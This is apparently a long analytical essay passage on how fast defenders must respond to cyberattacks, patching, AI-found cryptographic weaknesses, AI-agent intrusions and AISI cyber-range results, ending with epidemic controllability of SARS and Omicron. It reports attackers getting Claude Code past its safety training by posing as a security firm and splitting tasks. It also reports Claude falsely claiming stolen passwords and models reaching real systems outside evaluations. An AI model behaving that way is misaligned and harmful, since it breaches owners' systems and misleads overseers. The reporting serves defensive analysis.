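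The growing share of zero-days explains only part of that fall. The mix of zero-days and n-days barely changed as the average fell from 44 to 32 days, so attackers must have become quicker in some other way. Rapid7 says AI has "a part to play" in the recent acceleration, alongside a criminal market in which specialists break in and sell the access to others. Kutscher writes that 2025 was not the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), which argues that European product rules are poorly suited to fast-moving attacks, accepts that Zero Day Clock's data do not prove AI caused the change.

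This evidence is a weak guide to late 2026, because it is mostly from 2025 or earlier and the figures in *SoK* stop in July. AI could also shorten the time to exploit in a way that older averages would miss. Until now, attackers have been slow to use some flaws because they were hard to exploit. Mandiant's analysts contrast two flaws from 2023. Attackers quickly exploited a simple one in a WordPress payment plug-in once an exploit was available, but took much longer with a complicated one in Fortinet's network software, even though exploits and publicity came immediately. Jericho notes that the most potent exploits could take weeks to write. If AI can write them in hours, owners lose a delay that had protected them.

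The cost of that work has already fallen a long way. Gerlach reports that researcher Sean Heelan spent $50 using AI to produce more than 40 working exploits for a single flaw, getting past several standard protections. Yaron Dinkin and Eyal Kraft used groups of AI agents to find over 100 exploitable flaws in Windows drivers from companies including Intel and Nvidia, in 30 days and for about $4 a flaw. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks.

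### More flaws found, more patches to install

Defenders use the same abilities. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November 2026 that major vendors were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, CyberScoop, 2026). The agency said these attacks were not novel and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

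When defenders find a flaw first, attackers lose a potential zero-day. But attackers can study each fix, and owners have to install it. If AI doubles the number of patches and owners install them no faster, machines will spend more time exposed to publicly known flaws. The NCSC expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they own their systems and can change them, but warns that they will have to invest to realise it.

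Vendors have coped so far. Their median time to fix flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative rose to 148 days in the most recent quarter, above the programme's deadline, but that figure is based on only 28 cases from six weeks. Google's Chrome developers are faster. *SoK* found that they fixed outside reports in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026, compared with 50 days in 2020 to 2023, and fixed those that named an AI system as the finder in 16 to 26 days. Perhaps AI reports come with clearer evidence or concern simpler flaws. Chrome also updates itself, so its users have to do very little. The main delay is in organisations where staff have to test and install each patch.

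### Three days for the worst flaws

These staff can't treat every patch as urgent, and it is hard to tell which flaws attackers will choose. News coverage and public exploit code are poor guides. Mandiant found that 72 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2023 with public exploit code had no known attacks.

CISA tried to ease this problem with a directive to US civilian agencies on 10 June 2026. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* describes it as a shift towards patching the highest-risk flaws first. Before then, agencies had 15 days to patch flaws on systems open to the internet and about two weeks for anything in CISA's catalogue, according to the software vendor Automox. CISA said it changed the rules because attackers' use of AI might further shorten the time between the release of a patch and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes.

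Agencies now consider whether the system is exposed, whether there is evidence of attacks, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it gives them. Tenable, another vendor, counts 16 resulting categories. Agencies must deal with a flaw that meets all four criteria within three days. They have two weeks or two months to deal with others, or can leave them until the next scheduled upgrade. Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days* reports that at one large agency only 1 percent of flaws fell into the three-day group, and 60 percent could wait.

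Three days is a demanding target when the typical organisation takes 43, but the short list makes it more realistic. Even organisations that meet the target may be attacked before they patch, because a flaw enters the three-day group only if someone has already exploited it somewhere. A patch doesn't remove an intruder who got in earlier, which is presumably why agencies must also check those systems for signs of a break-in.

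Under the directive, CISA sets the order and deadlines for patching, and each agency patches its own systems. Private companies don't have to follow the directive, but many could reasonably copy it, since the same flaws threaten them too.

### Proving that a flaw is absent

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to rule out certain flaws, so owners never have to race to patch them. The programmer states a property exactly, for instance that a program never reads outside its allotted memory, and writes a proof that the code has this property. A separate program then checks each step of the proof. Unlike testing, which tries only some inputs, the proof covers every input that meets its assumptions.

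The method has been too laborious for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are code that many other programs reuse. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs it found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of a library for RISC-V chips. Single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

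This protects better than a patch because it removes a whole class of flaws, including those that nobody has discovered, and it holds however fast attackers become. But the RISC-V proof doesn't cover larger inputs or programs with several threads, and a program with perfect memory handling can still let in anyone who guesses a password. Owners of old machines also have to install the verified version, much as they would a patch.

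### The cost of hurrying

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost the use of their systems. The update contained new data to help the company's software recognise attacks, and CrowdStrike sent such data to all customers at once to protect them quickly. The update referred to a 21st input value when the software supplied only 20, so the software tried to read memory it should not have touched. A suitable proof would have ruled out this kind of memory error.

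CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This was quick, but too late for machines that had already crashed, many of which could not restart until someone repaired them by hand. Even customers who ran an older version of the software to avoid untested changes received the faulty data.

A centrally pushed update doesn't depend on owners to install it, but a mistake in it spreads as fast as the protection. The usual remedy is to send an update to a few machines first. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty update to 1 percent of machines and waited an hour, perhaps 85,000 would have crashed. But as Brumley and colleagues pointed out in 2008, attackers who receive a security patch early can work out the flaw it fixes and attack machines that are still waiting. Staged release therefore makes most sense when the threat is not yet urgent. For the few flaws already under wide attack, it may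 be better to send the patch to every machine at once and accept some risk of a crash.

AI has made this choice more frequent. In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA) within a week. The Associated Press reports in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. But the director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on patching, as organisations rushed to fix flaws that AI had found.

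### Encryption that takes years to replace

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies say they told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) reports that the NCSC confirmed the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use.

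Withholding the details creates warning time, much as a private report to a vendor does, but people need more of it here. A vendor asks for about four months to write a patch. The replacement encryption already exists, but installing it everywhere is slow because both ends of a connection have to support it and encryption is built into equipment that may stay in service for decades. In 2022 the US government set a target of completing most of its own move to post-quantum cryptography by 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish theirs in the first half of 2027, and on 2 December the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch.

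The secret may not last that long. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so others with similar models might do the same. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026).

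A weakness is much easier to deal with if it is found before anyone depends on the system. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how researchers using Claude Mythos Preview greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, in July 2026. No production system was affected. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world was choosing new ones anyway. Green's point is fair for the new methods, but the December findings concern the old ones, which people still use.

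Encrypted messages raise a further problem, because an eavesdropper can record them now and read them once a method of breaking the encryption becomes available. The mathematician Michele Mosca put this into a simple inequality, originally for quantum computers. Let x be the number of years a message must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the encryption, and z the years until an attacker can break it. There is a problem if

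x + y > z

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 20 years and needs five years to change its encryption, while an attacker will be able to break the old encryption in 15 years. A record sent just before the change must stay secret until year 25, but the attacker can read it from year 15. The change comes too late to protect that record, even though the hospital finishes it ten years before the attacker can break the old encryption.

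Withholding the details can make z longer. Faster replacement makes y shorter, but it protects only messages sent afterwards, because nobody can patch a copy that someone else has already stored. The threat to stored messages is therefore prevent-only, even if the harm takes decades to arrive. Since the companies have not named the algorithms, outsiders can't tell whether any recorded traffic is at risk from these weaknesses. An organisation with secrets that must last for decades has good reason to move those secrets to the new standards first.

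## Intrusions carried out by AI agents

When an attacker first gets into a computer on a company's network, through a stolen password or an unpatched flaw, the company may not have lost anything yet. One office laptop seldom holds what the attacker wants, so they still have to explore the network and reach the machines that matter. The company can use that time to find them and shut them out. AI agents can now do much of the attacker's work, and do it faster.

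### Timing an intrusion

An intrusion begins with entry, when the attacker gains control of a first machine or account. The attacker then moves to other machines. Security companies call the time from entry to the first such move the breakout time. Next, the attacker steals data or does damage, for instance by encrypting files and demanding a ransom to unlock them (ransomware). The dwell time is the time from entry to detection, when someone recognises the intrusion. Containment is complete once the defenders have disconnected enough machines and disabled enough accounts to stop the attacker going further. Repairs come later and can take weeks.

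Entry is time zero, D is the dwell time, and R is the time from detection to containment. Harm usually stays small while the attacker explores, then jumps when they copy the customer database or lock the servers, rather than doubling at a steady rate. The response window is therefore roughly the time from entry to that jump, as in Schwartau's jewellery shop example, although here it may last a month.

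CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* puts the average breakout time for criminal groups in 2025 at 29 minutes, down from 48 the year before. *M-Trends 2025* gives dwell times for the break-ins Mandiant investigated in 2024. Analytics Drift's *AI Made Cyberattacks Faster Than Patches. Mandiant’s Data Proves It* reports newer Mandiant figures for spies and for hand-offs, in which one criminal group passes its access to another. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* covers containment as well as detection.

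| Measurement | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-off (Mandiant, 2025) | First group gets in | Second group has access | 22 seconds |
| Breakout (CrowdStrike, 2025) | Entry | Attacker reaches another machine | Average of 29 minutes |
| Dwell time, attacker announces the break-in (Mandiant, 2024) | Entry | Detection | Median of 5 days |
| Dwell time, victim finds the break-in (Mandiant, 2024) | Entry | Detection | Median of 10 days |
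| Dwell time, another outsider reports it (Mandiant, 2024) | Entry | Detection | Median of 26 days |
| Dwell time, espionage (Mandiant, 2025) | Entry | Detection | Median of 122 days |
| Time to identify a breach (IBM, 2025) | Entry | Detection | Average of 181 days |
| Time to contain a breach (IBM, 2025) | Detection | Service restored | Average of 60 days |

IBM's figures are much longer partly because they are averages rather than medians. IBM also counts containment time until the victim has restored service, so many attackers probably lost access well before day 60.

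Whether defenders are fast enough depends on what they are trying to prevent. If software raises an alarm five minutes after an intruder enters, an analyst studies it for 20 minutes, and disconnecting the machine takes another five, the machine is cut off half an hour after entry. That is a minute too late to confine an average criminal group to one machine, but more than early enough to prevent a theft planned for the following week.

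### Why 22 seconds and 122 days can both be right

Criminals who break into networks in bulk often leave the extortion to another group. In 2022 the hand-off took more than eight hours. A hand-off of twenty-two seconds is too short for anyone to find a buyer and agree a price, so presumably the groups arrange the sale beforehand and the first group's software lets the second in automatically.

No security team can respond within 22 seconds, but the hand-off itself does no damage, so the team still has until the second group steals or encrypts something. However, the team has lost the eight hours in which a minor infection was likely to stay minor. If staff leave a low-priority alert until the end of the shift, as they used to, they may now find an extortion group already at work.

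Extortionists have to reveal themselves to get paid, which helps explain the five-day median for break-ins that attackers announce. That median depends more on when the criminals choose to come forward than on how vigilant the victims are. A spy reading a ministry's email has good reason to work slowly and avoid notice. The figure of 122 days is probably too low for espionage in general, because investigators can't measure the length of intrusions that nobody has found. In November 2026 the Bulgarian government announced that it had cut off spies who had been inside its networks for five years (Whitehouse, 2026, *CTO at NCSC Summary*).

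Defenders also have different amounts of time to respond to these two kinds of attacker. Those who respond to a ransomware intrusion on its third day may prevent nearly all the harm, but a spy can take something valuable on the first day, so a response in the fourth month can only limit the loss.

### A spying campaign run through Claude

Attackers had used AI agents in several serious intrusions by the end of 2025. In July, one person used them to extort 17 organisations within a month, and in December another used AI coding tools to break into more than ten Mexican government agencies, according to Analytics Drift. The best-documented campaign came between these two, and Anthropic described it that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*.

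The attackers, who Anthropic believes were a Chinese state-sponsored group, targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. To get past Claude's safety training, they told it that it worked for a legitimate security firm carrying out defensive tests, and split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless.

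Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. It mapped the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses and tested them, collected passwords, moved between machines and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. It also documented its work so that others could continue it. At its busiest it made thousands of requests, often several a second, a pace no human team could match.

People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion. They approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to get further in, and the final choice of what to take. They also had to check Claude's work, since it sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovered secret. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

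Anthropic noticed the suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. It spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it identified them, warning the affected organisations and coordinating with the authorities. By then the attackers had succeeded against a small number of targets. Anthropic did not publish the campaign's starting date, so it is unknown how long the activity went undetected. Ten days is reasonable for an investigation, but long if an agent making several requests a second still has a working account.

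As the AI provider, Anthropic was unusually well placed to notice this campaign because it could see one customer's accounts working against many targets, while each target could see only the activity on its own network. Some outside researchers reasonably complained that Anthropic's report contained no technical traces that other organisations could look for in their own records.

### Old weaknesses, found in minutes

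A year later, attacks with AI agents had become common enough to show up in a national agency's caseload. The NCSC published three posts on the subject between September and December 2026. The first appeared on 21 September, before the marked rise in attacks was apparent. The second, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* by Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, reported the rise on 24 November.

Most of these attackers use agentic offensive frameworks, software that directs a language model through the steps of an intrusion. Developers originally built these frameworks so that organisations could test their own defences. Artex is now getting the most attention. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that it was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October, and that the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use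 it.

In the incidents the NCSC describes, agents quickly tried one internet-facing service after another. Some services went down under the load. In other cases the attackers gained a foothold and exploited it with more agents or by hand. Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, quotes its finding that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents used common tools. Agents made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. An agent searches exhaustively and learns at once from a failed attempt, so it can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

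Old security advice has become more urgent because cheap AI agents can find badly protected services that human attackers lacked the patience to look for. Many organisations were safe with such services because they were obscure, but obscurity no longer protects them.

Much more capable models have also got into systems through ordinary carelessness. Martin (2026) recounts in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The owners of those systems needed to notice and respond just as they would have if a criminal had been involved.

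The frameworks are noisy on a network, so defenders can detect them easily, which shortens D. The NCSC warns that this may change if later frameworks are designed for stealth. Its caseload could also make attacks look easier to detect than they are, because noisy attacks are more likely to be noticed and reported than quiet ones.

### The test behind the December warning

The third post, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, appeared on 1 December. It followed a result from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company. A later version of the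 model finished it in six of ten attempts and completed a second range in three of ten.

AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The Next Web's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and the NCSC reviewed its design. In earlier ranges, AISI had left a way through for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had stronger controls and no planted route.

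| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve attempts is strong evidence that the model would usually succeed on this particular network. If its true success rate were below 78 percent, a perfect score would happen less than one time in twenty. AISI also saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in its ranges before.

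Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's limits. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. It had automated security controls, but no security team watching or responding. AISI also made a setup mistake that gave the models more access to internal systems than it intended. The models had no passwords, but AISI says they effectively started like an attacker who already had a foothold. The next version will separately test attacks from outside and attacks from a foothold.

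Because of that mistake, the test mostly timed what happens after entry. It estimated that, if nobody interferes, the response window is typically about 15 hours, and it was five hours in the worst run. Victims who found break-ins themselves in 2024 took a median of ten days, more than fifteen times the typical window. That comparison could be too pessimistic, since a busy agent may set off alarms that a careful human wouldn't. The test can't show whether this would happen, because nobody was monitoring for alarms.

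The NCSC said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet its basic standards. It also warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably defeat any well-protected organisation, and expected such attacks to be detectable, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing a test doesn't show how much more a model could do.

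### Attackers can afford mistakes

In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, David Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders can't yet use agents to work faster, even if attackers can.

Attackers get a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or fails and malicious software either contacts its owner or doesn't. An AI agent can therefore keep trying different actions until one works. Defenders often have no such signal, because a network with no visible suspicious activity may be safe or may contain a hidden intruder. An automated defender therefore has difficulty telling whether its last action helped.

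Mistakes also have worse consequences for defenders than for attackers. An attacker whose attack fails usually loses a little time and money. A defender works on the live systems that the business depends on, where a bad patch can cut off remote access and a careless firewall rule can stop the company taking orders. Chismon observes that some board members would see little difference between an attacker bringing down the company's computers and its own defences doing so, except that they can't reprimand the attacker. He concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, so R again includes human deliberation.

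Even a correct decision can be disruptive. Whitehouse notes that in November 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took some of its online services offline as a precaution after discovering an intrusion. This response cut people off from services they needed, whatever the attacker had been planning.

Chismon's argument is persuasive for actions that could stop a business, but a company doesn't need equal confidence before every action. Let p be the probability that an alarm is genuine, B the damage that an immediate disconnection would prevent if it is, and C the cost of disconnecting the machine for nothing. Acting at once is worthwhile on average if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

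p > C/(B + C)

If an intrusion would cost a company $1 million, and disconnecting one employee's laptop by mistake would cost $500 in lost work, software should disconnect the laptop even if only one alarm in 2,000 is genuine. Disconnecting the server that handles all the company's payments by mistake would cost $500,000, so software should do that only if the alarm has at least a one-in-three chance of being right. The Strategic Air Command followed similar reasoning in 1980 when it let bomber crews start their engines on weak evidence.

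Chismon's own framework has the same tendency. Under it, organisations judge an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Disconnecting one laptop does well on all five, since an employee can be back at work within minutes of a false alarm. He suggests starting with an even safer task, such as having AI summarise reports of new threats for human analysts.

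### Containment without waiting for a person

Commercial security software can already disconnect a machine or suspend an account automatically. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes two organisations that let CISA staff attack them as a test. At one of them, quick containment stopped the first intrusion, but other routes remained open to an attacker with a trusted account or another foothold inside. Disconnecting a laptop, for example, does little to stop an attacker who has stolen a password that works from any computer.

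An attacker who learns what makes the software suspend an account could also set off false alarms that lock out the administrators who would otherwise respond. A company might reasonably let software isolate a few machines without approval but require a person to approve isolating a hundred machines or any essential system.

Defenders can also avoid breaking the live system by working on a copy. Over two weeks, AISI used several advanced models to look for faults in the staging copy of its own research platform, where engineers try out changes. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. A mistake there would have inconvenienced the engineers at most. This kind of work avoids Chismon's objection because it happens before an attack, when people have time to check what the AI suggests.

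Futurescot reports that the NCSC eventually hopes to use "red" agents that search for weaknesses and "blue" agents that detect and contain breaches at machine speed. The NCSC is building this capability, called Cyber Shield, for government networks and critical infrastructure. But Chismon says that making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy is still an unsolved problem, and that organisations can't wait for a solution.

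Until then, the strongest reply to his worry is his own point, in the November post he co-wrote, that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. An organisation that takes a forgotten service off the internet doesn't need to respond to an attack on it in minutes, whether by machine or by hand. The NCSC's cases are good evidence about the cheap frameworks of autumn 2026, but weaker evidence about models like GPT-6.2 Astra, which got through a network that followed many of the recommended practices and had no planted weakness.

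### Who has to act

An organisation can do a good deal alone, whatever other organisations do, so a decentralized response can work well here, as it could have with patches against Slammer. The NCSC's December advice is to first remove internet access from anything that doesn't need it, then patch what remains online within hours and monitor it continuously. It also recommends replacing or disconnecting old systems that nobody can patch or monitor, and using passkeys, which are much harder to steal than passwords. Tested backups don't stop an intrusion, but they reduce the harm if an intruder encrypts files.

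Detection benefits more from outside help. In 57 percent of Mandiant's cases in 2024, the victim first learned of the break-in from someone else, sometimes the attacker. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a test in which the defenders detected much of the activity on some of their machines only after CISA told them which flaw its team had used to get in. The evidence was already on their network, but they needed to know what to look for. Technical details from one victim can therefore shorten D for others, if the details arrive in time and the recipients have staff to use them.

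Cheap agents make it more likely that many organisations will need help at once. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, attacking a thousand networks like Zero Energy would take about $168,000. The victims would compete for the same investigators and government specialists, so R would grow even for organisations whose plans assumed expert help within the hour.

An AI provider can act against many attacks at once by closing the accounts that run them, as Anthropic did in 2025. It can also restrict access to the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards against cyberattacks than the version AISI tested, and vets users who want broader access. But many of the attackers in the NCSC's cases used open models, which they can run on their own machines, or bought access from illegal resellers, who make it harder for a provider to see who is behind a request.

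Open models trail the best models by four to six months, and the NCSC expects them to match the abilities of the Astra models during 2027. Once they do, no provider will be able to shut off every agent with these abilities. Organisations that now rely on providers to hold back the most capable attackers have until then to fix old weaknesses and decide which machines their software may disconnect without human approval.

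## SARS in 2003 and Omicron in 2021

Isolating sick people works only if health officials reach them before they have infected many others. In 2003, officials stopped the coronavirus that causes SARS, a severe lung disease, after it had killed about 800 people. In late 2021, most countries could not stop Omicron, a variant of the related coronavirus that causes Covid-19. Omicron infected about a third of the people in England in ten weeks.

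### Infectious without symptoms

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune or taking precautions. An outbreak can keep growing only if R0 is above 1. The incubation period is the time from infection to the first symptoms. Some people pass a disease on during that period, and others pass it on without ever having symptoms. θ (theta) is the share of all transmission that happens in these two ways.

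Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, proposed θ as a guide to whether simple measures could stop an outbreak before there is a vaccine or a treatment. Their model describes an infected person with two curves. β(τ) is how infectious the person is at time τ after infection, and S(τ) is the probability that he or she still has no symptoms. R0 is the area under the first curve,

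R0 = ∫ β(τ) dτ

and θ is the fraction of that area that comes from people without symptoms,

θ = ∫ β(τ) S(τ) dτ / R0

How fast the outbreak grows also depends on the generation time, Tg, the average time between a person's infection and the infections he or she causes. The doubling time is roughly ln 2 × Tg/(R0 − 1). If R0 is 3 and a generation lasts ten days, cases double about every three and a half days. With the three-day generation that Fraser and colleagues assume for influenza, they double about every day.

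The researchers tested two measures: isolating people when they develop symptoms, and tracing and quarantining the people they have already infected. The model covers only the early part of an outbreak and assumes that everyone in a community is equally likely to meet everyone else.

### The limit on isolation

Suppose officials isolate every sick person perfectly at the first symptom. Each infected person will still have infected R0 × θ others without showing any sign of illness, and isolation does nothing about those. If R0 × θ is below 1, each generation of cases is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. If it is above 1, the outbreak keeps growing. Isolation alone can therefore succeed only if

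θ < 1/R0

For SARS, the least favourable of the main estimates are an R0 of 4 and a θ of 11 percent, which multiply to 0.44. With isolation, a hundred cases would lead to 44, then 19, then about nine. An influenza strain with an R0 of 3 and a θ of 40 percent gives 1.2, so a hundred cases would lead to 120, then 144, then 173. Without isolation, the first hundred influenza cases would lead to 300, so isolation would slow the spread a great deal but would not stop it.

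The table gives the estimates for all four diseases that Fraser and colleagues examined. The last column is 1/θ.

| Disease | R0 | θ | Highest R0 that perfect isolation could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | Under 11% | Over 9 |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | Under 20% | Over 5 |
| Pandemic influenza | Under 21 | 30 to 50% | 2 to 3.3 |
| HIV | Up to about 5 | Over 80% | Under 1.25 |

The estimate for SARS is better supported than the one for influenza. For SARS, the researchers had patient records and measurements of how much virus patients shed, and they chose assumptions that made θ as large as plausible. For influenza, the upper bound on R0 comes from a single outbreak at a boys' boarding school in 1978, and the timing of infectiousness comes partly from an unpublished Soviet experiment. Even so, influenza's θ would have to be far below the estimate for isolation to stop a highly contagious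 strain.

R0 and θ count equally in this limit. A disease with an R0 of 2 and a θ of 60 percent would escape perfect isolation, while one with an R0 of 4 and a θ of 20 percent would not, even though each case of it infects twice as many people. The generation time doesn't appear at all. If isolation really is immediate, it works as well against a fast disease as against a slow one, because what matters is whether people show symptoms before they infect others. (Blacklisting Code Red would have followed the same logic, but infected machines had no incubation period. Defenders would have had to cut each one off before it found its next victim, which took about half an hour on average.)

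Real isolation is never perfect. If it prevents a fraction ε of the transmission that would follow the first symptoms, each case infects

R0 × (1 − ε + εθ)

others. With the same pessimistic figures for SARS, isolation that is 90 percent effective brings this down to 0.8. At 75 percent it is 1.3, and the outbreak grows.

Contact tracing can close that gap, because one person's symptoms are a warning about people who have none yet. Fraser and colleagues found that when isolation was more than 90 percent effective, adding perfect tracing could reduce transmission by up to a further factor of four. Tracing helps most at intermediate values of θ. They predict that isolation and tracing together would control smallpox even at an R0 of 10. The two measures would probably fail to control influenza, because tracers would have to find people within its incubation period of only about two days. They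 would also have done little against the early spread of HIV, which people can carry for years without knowing it.

### How delay uses up the advantage

In practice people do not go into isolation at the first symptom, so Fraser and colleagues redefine θ as the share of transmission that happens before a person is isolated. Every delay therefore raises θ. Someone who starts to feel ill with influenza at work may stay until the end of the day, which is a long delay for a disease that moves so quickly.

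Officials had much more time to isolate patients with SARS. These patients seem to have been most infectious five to ten days after they fell ill, and investigators had found no confirmed transmission from anyone without symptoms. Late in the Hong Kong outbreak, patients still waited two days or more before entering hospital, although public announcements urging them to come forward had shortened the delay. With influenza, much of the infectious period would have passed in two days. Isolating certain patients earlier could have prevented even more SARS cases, since a few superspreading events caused a large proportion of all cases.

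A controlled outbreak can also get out of control if the response slows down. Parag, in *How to measure the controllability of an infectious disease?* (2024), uses an engineering concept called the delay margin, which is the extra lag a system can tolerate before it becomes unstable. In one of his examples, control measures cut the reproduction number from 4 to 0.5, but an added lag of about four days is enough to lose control. He acknowledges that nobody knows exactly how real measures change the timing of infections, so the four days are only an illustration. Still, the example shows why a low reproduction number today is weak evidence that a health service can safely work more slowly.

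The original Covid-19 virus was about as contagious as SARS. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) puts its R0 at about 2.79. At that value, perfect isolation fails if θ is above 36 percent, and isolation that is 75 percent effective fails if θ is above 14 percent. *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), a review by 27 epidemic modellers, attributes the different outcomes of the two viruses largely to θ, because a substantial proportion of Covid-19 infections come from people without symptoms. Omicron was more contagious than the original virus, which lowered these limits on θ.

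### Omicron's first hundred days

The first complete Omicron genome came from a sample taken in Botswana on 11 November 2021, according to *SARS‐CoV‐2 Omicron variant*, a review of the variant and vaccines against it. South Africa reported 305 Covid-19 cases that day and 37,875 on 13 December. If changes in testing did not distort the numbers much, daily cases doubled about every four and a half days.

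The United States reported its first Omicron case on 1 December. *Analysis of distribution characteristics of COVID-19 in America* reports that the older Delta variant still made up more than 99 percent of US infections on 4 December. Omicron had reached 41 percent two weeks later and 95 percent by the end of January. In England, random testing reported in *Dynamics of competing SARS-CoV-2 variants during the Omicron epidemic in England* showed that about 7 percent of the population had the virus when the wave first peaked in January.

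Gopal and colleagues report that Omicron infected a quarter of North Americans and nearly half of Europeans within 100 days. The North American figure is well supported, although the evidence covers only the United States. Clarke, Jones and colleagues tested leftover blood samples for antibodies that infection produces but the vaccines in use there do not (*Seroprevalence of Infection-Induced SARS-CoV-2 Antibodies*, 2022). The share of people with these antibodies rose from 33.5 percent in December to 57.7 percent in February. Among children under 12, it rose from 44 to 75 percent. The number of infections was probably higher, because this method can't count repeat infections.

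The European figure of a half is weaker. Gopal and colleagues took it from an article that the health statistician Christopher Murray published on 19 January 2022, a month before the hundred days ended. The same article forecast that Omicron would infect more than half the world by the end of March, according to ThePrint. The best measurement comes from a survey that repeatedly tested 451,079 people in England, most of them from randomly chosen households. *The cumulative incidence and infection hospitalisation risk of SARS-CoV-2 by variant* (2026) uses the survey to estimate that 35 percent of the population caught the virus between mid-December and about 20 February, which was almost exactly day 100. The estimate covers only England, but it suggests that a third is a safer figure for Europe than a half.

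Some countries had far fewer infections that winter. *National seroepidemiological study of COVID‐19 after the initial rollout of vaccines* found that the share of people in Japan with antibodies from infection rose only from 2.2 to 3.5 percent between December and February–March. The second survey took place near the peak of the wave, so it will have missed people infected too recently to have antibodies. China suppressed the virus with lockdowns and compulsory testing for nearly three years before Omicron overwhelmed these measures.

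### Vaccines in 586, 130 or 100 days

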